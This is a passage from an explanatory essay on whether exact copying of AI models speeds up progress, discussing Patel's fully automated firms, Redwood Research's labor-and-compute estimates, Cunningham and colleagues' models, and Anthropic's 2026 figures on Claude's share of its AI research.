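Some people expect exact copying to matter far more than these calculations suggest. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that digital models have an advantage over brains because identical copies can learn from different data and then share the changes to their weights. Pooling what the copies learn avoids the waste in Strimling and colleagues' model, where each newcomer copies only one person. It works best if the copies combine their changes often, so it suits long, separate lines of research less well.

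Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, applies the idea of exact copying to companies in *What fully automated firms will look like*. Companies struggle to hire and train talented people. If an AI system could do everything a top engineer can, a company could make a million copies of it, each with the same skills and judgment. It could also copy whole teams that work well together. Because thousands of copies would share the cost of training, each could have expertise that would take a person decades to acquire.

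Patel expects such firms to benefit from "massive population size and perfect knowledge transfer". He draws on Henrich's later work, which treats societies as collective brains whose inventiveness depends on how freely information moves between people. Patel describes a central model that would send out specialized copies and absorb what they learn. That would solve the problem of combining separate discoveries, but it is the least certain part of his proposal. He gives the essay only a 25 percent chance of being roughly right about how such firms would work.

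Patel also writes that a company's internal plans need an outside measure of success, which markets provide through profits and losses. He describes this feedback as slower than internal planning but unbiased. Even a company with a million copies of its best manager would have to wait to see what customers buy to learn whether its plans worked.

Brinkmann and colleagues' 2023 work on "machine culture" gives a broader account. According to the summary in *Technohybridism* (2026), machines now generate, transmit and select cultural variants. Exact copying concerns only transmission. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) also treats AI's effects on these three processes separately, and notes that recommender systems change who learns from whom. AI might therefore greatly speed up accumulation, for example by producing better ideas, even if exact copying contributed little.

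### The case for diminishing returns

The main objection to Patel's argument is that extra workers are less valuable than faster workers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes this distinction in discussing how much AI speeds up AI research. If every employee worked four times as fast, each step in a long project would take a quarter of the time. A company with four times as many employees could not speed up its projects nearly as much, because many steps can't start until earlier ones finish.

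Even faster workers would not speed up AI progress in proportion, because they also need computing power for experiments. Redwood Research guesses that the speed of AI research is proportional to

(speed of labor)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

If labor becomes four times as fast and computing power stays the same, research becomes about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood Research also assumes that a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster labor does not affect. Overall progress would then be about 1.75 times as fast. Labor would have to become about 5.3 times as fast for overall progress to become twice as fast.

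These exponents are informed guesses, and the answer depends heavily on them. Redwood Research considers labor exponents between 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. Doubling progress would take labor that is 3.7 times as fast at an exponent of 0.7, and 21 times as fast at 0.3.

Cunningham and colleagues offer another way to estimate the value of more copies. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, a 1 percent increase in an input should raise research effort by about 1 percent times that input's share of spending. If running AI agents accounted for 10 percent of spending, and that share stayed the same, ten times as many equally good agents would raise research effort by about 26 percent (10^0.1 ≈ 1.26). They found no data on the actual share.

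Their model also allows for short bursts of progress. Suppose that training an AI model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and that AI agents are good at improving only one of them. Even if they reduced the computing power used by that process to zero, training would still use half as much as before. Progress would then stall unless the agents also learned to improve the other process.

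### What the 2026 figures measure

Raj, in *AI is now building AI* (2026), reports figures Anthropic has published on how it uses AI in its own research. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August. Anthropic's AI system, Claude, "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, meaning that it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

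These figures describe who does the work, not how fast it progresses. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based them on internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to rate AI-generated work carries risks.

Progress is also hard to predict from the number of agents. Under Henrich's equation with α = 0, 30,000 agents working on one problem would gain 10.9β per cycle. If they split up evenly among 300 problems, each group of 100 would gain 5.2β per cycle. Splitting up produces far more progress in total but less on any single problem.

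Evidence about the pace of research is weaker. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that technical staff who answered a survey estimated a fourfold increase in productivity from using its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would require an effect roughly ten times larger than it observed. Redwood Research finds this puzzling, because it estimates that a true fourfold speedup would nearly double the pace of progress. It suspects that the survey overstated the effect and that labor really sped up by a factor of about 1.55, which by its formula would make overall progress about 18 percent faster.

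In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the research organization METR (2026) also criticized an earlier survey of the company's staff. It wrote that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, concludes more generally that existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast the automation of AI research.

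Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as human labor and computing power for training. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They calculated that such acceleration would require each additional point on the index to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent.

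For comparison, they spread the fourfold increase from Anthropic's survey over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. This gives about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold even though they consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. Redwood Research's estimate of 1.55 would give less than 3 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues do not take this as proof that a self-sustaining acceleration is far away, because the 9 percent is an average over more than a year and they believe the effect is growing. They cite OpenAI's report from July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. They also stress that several of their inputs are very uncertain.

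Neither set of figures isolates the effect of exact copying. All of Anthropic's agents run on copied weights, so there is no group without copying to compare them with. The models also improved over the same months, and the company found new uses for them. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, copying is part of the reason a company can add AI researchers by paying for more computing power, but the model has no separate term for copying.

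Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment that would come closer. AI companies could randomly give research teams different amounts of labor and computing power for experiments, and could replace some human labor with AI agents to save money. This would show how much additional agents contribute when computing power is fixed. To measure the value of exact copying itself, researchers would also have to compare equal numbers of agents that start with an exact copy of everything the best agent had learned and agents that have to learn it from that agent's notes.
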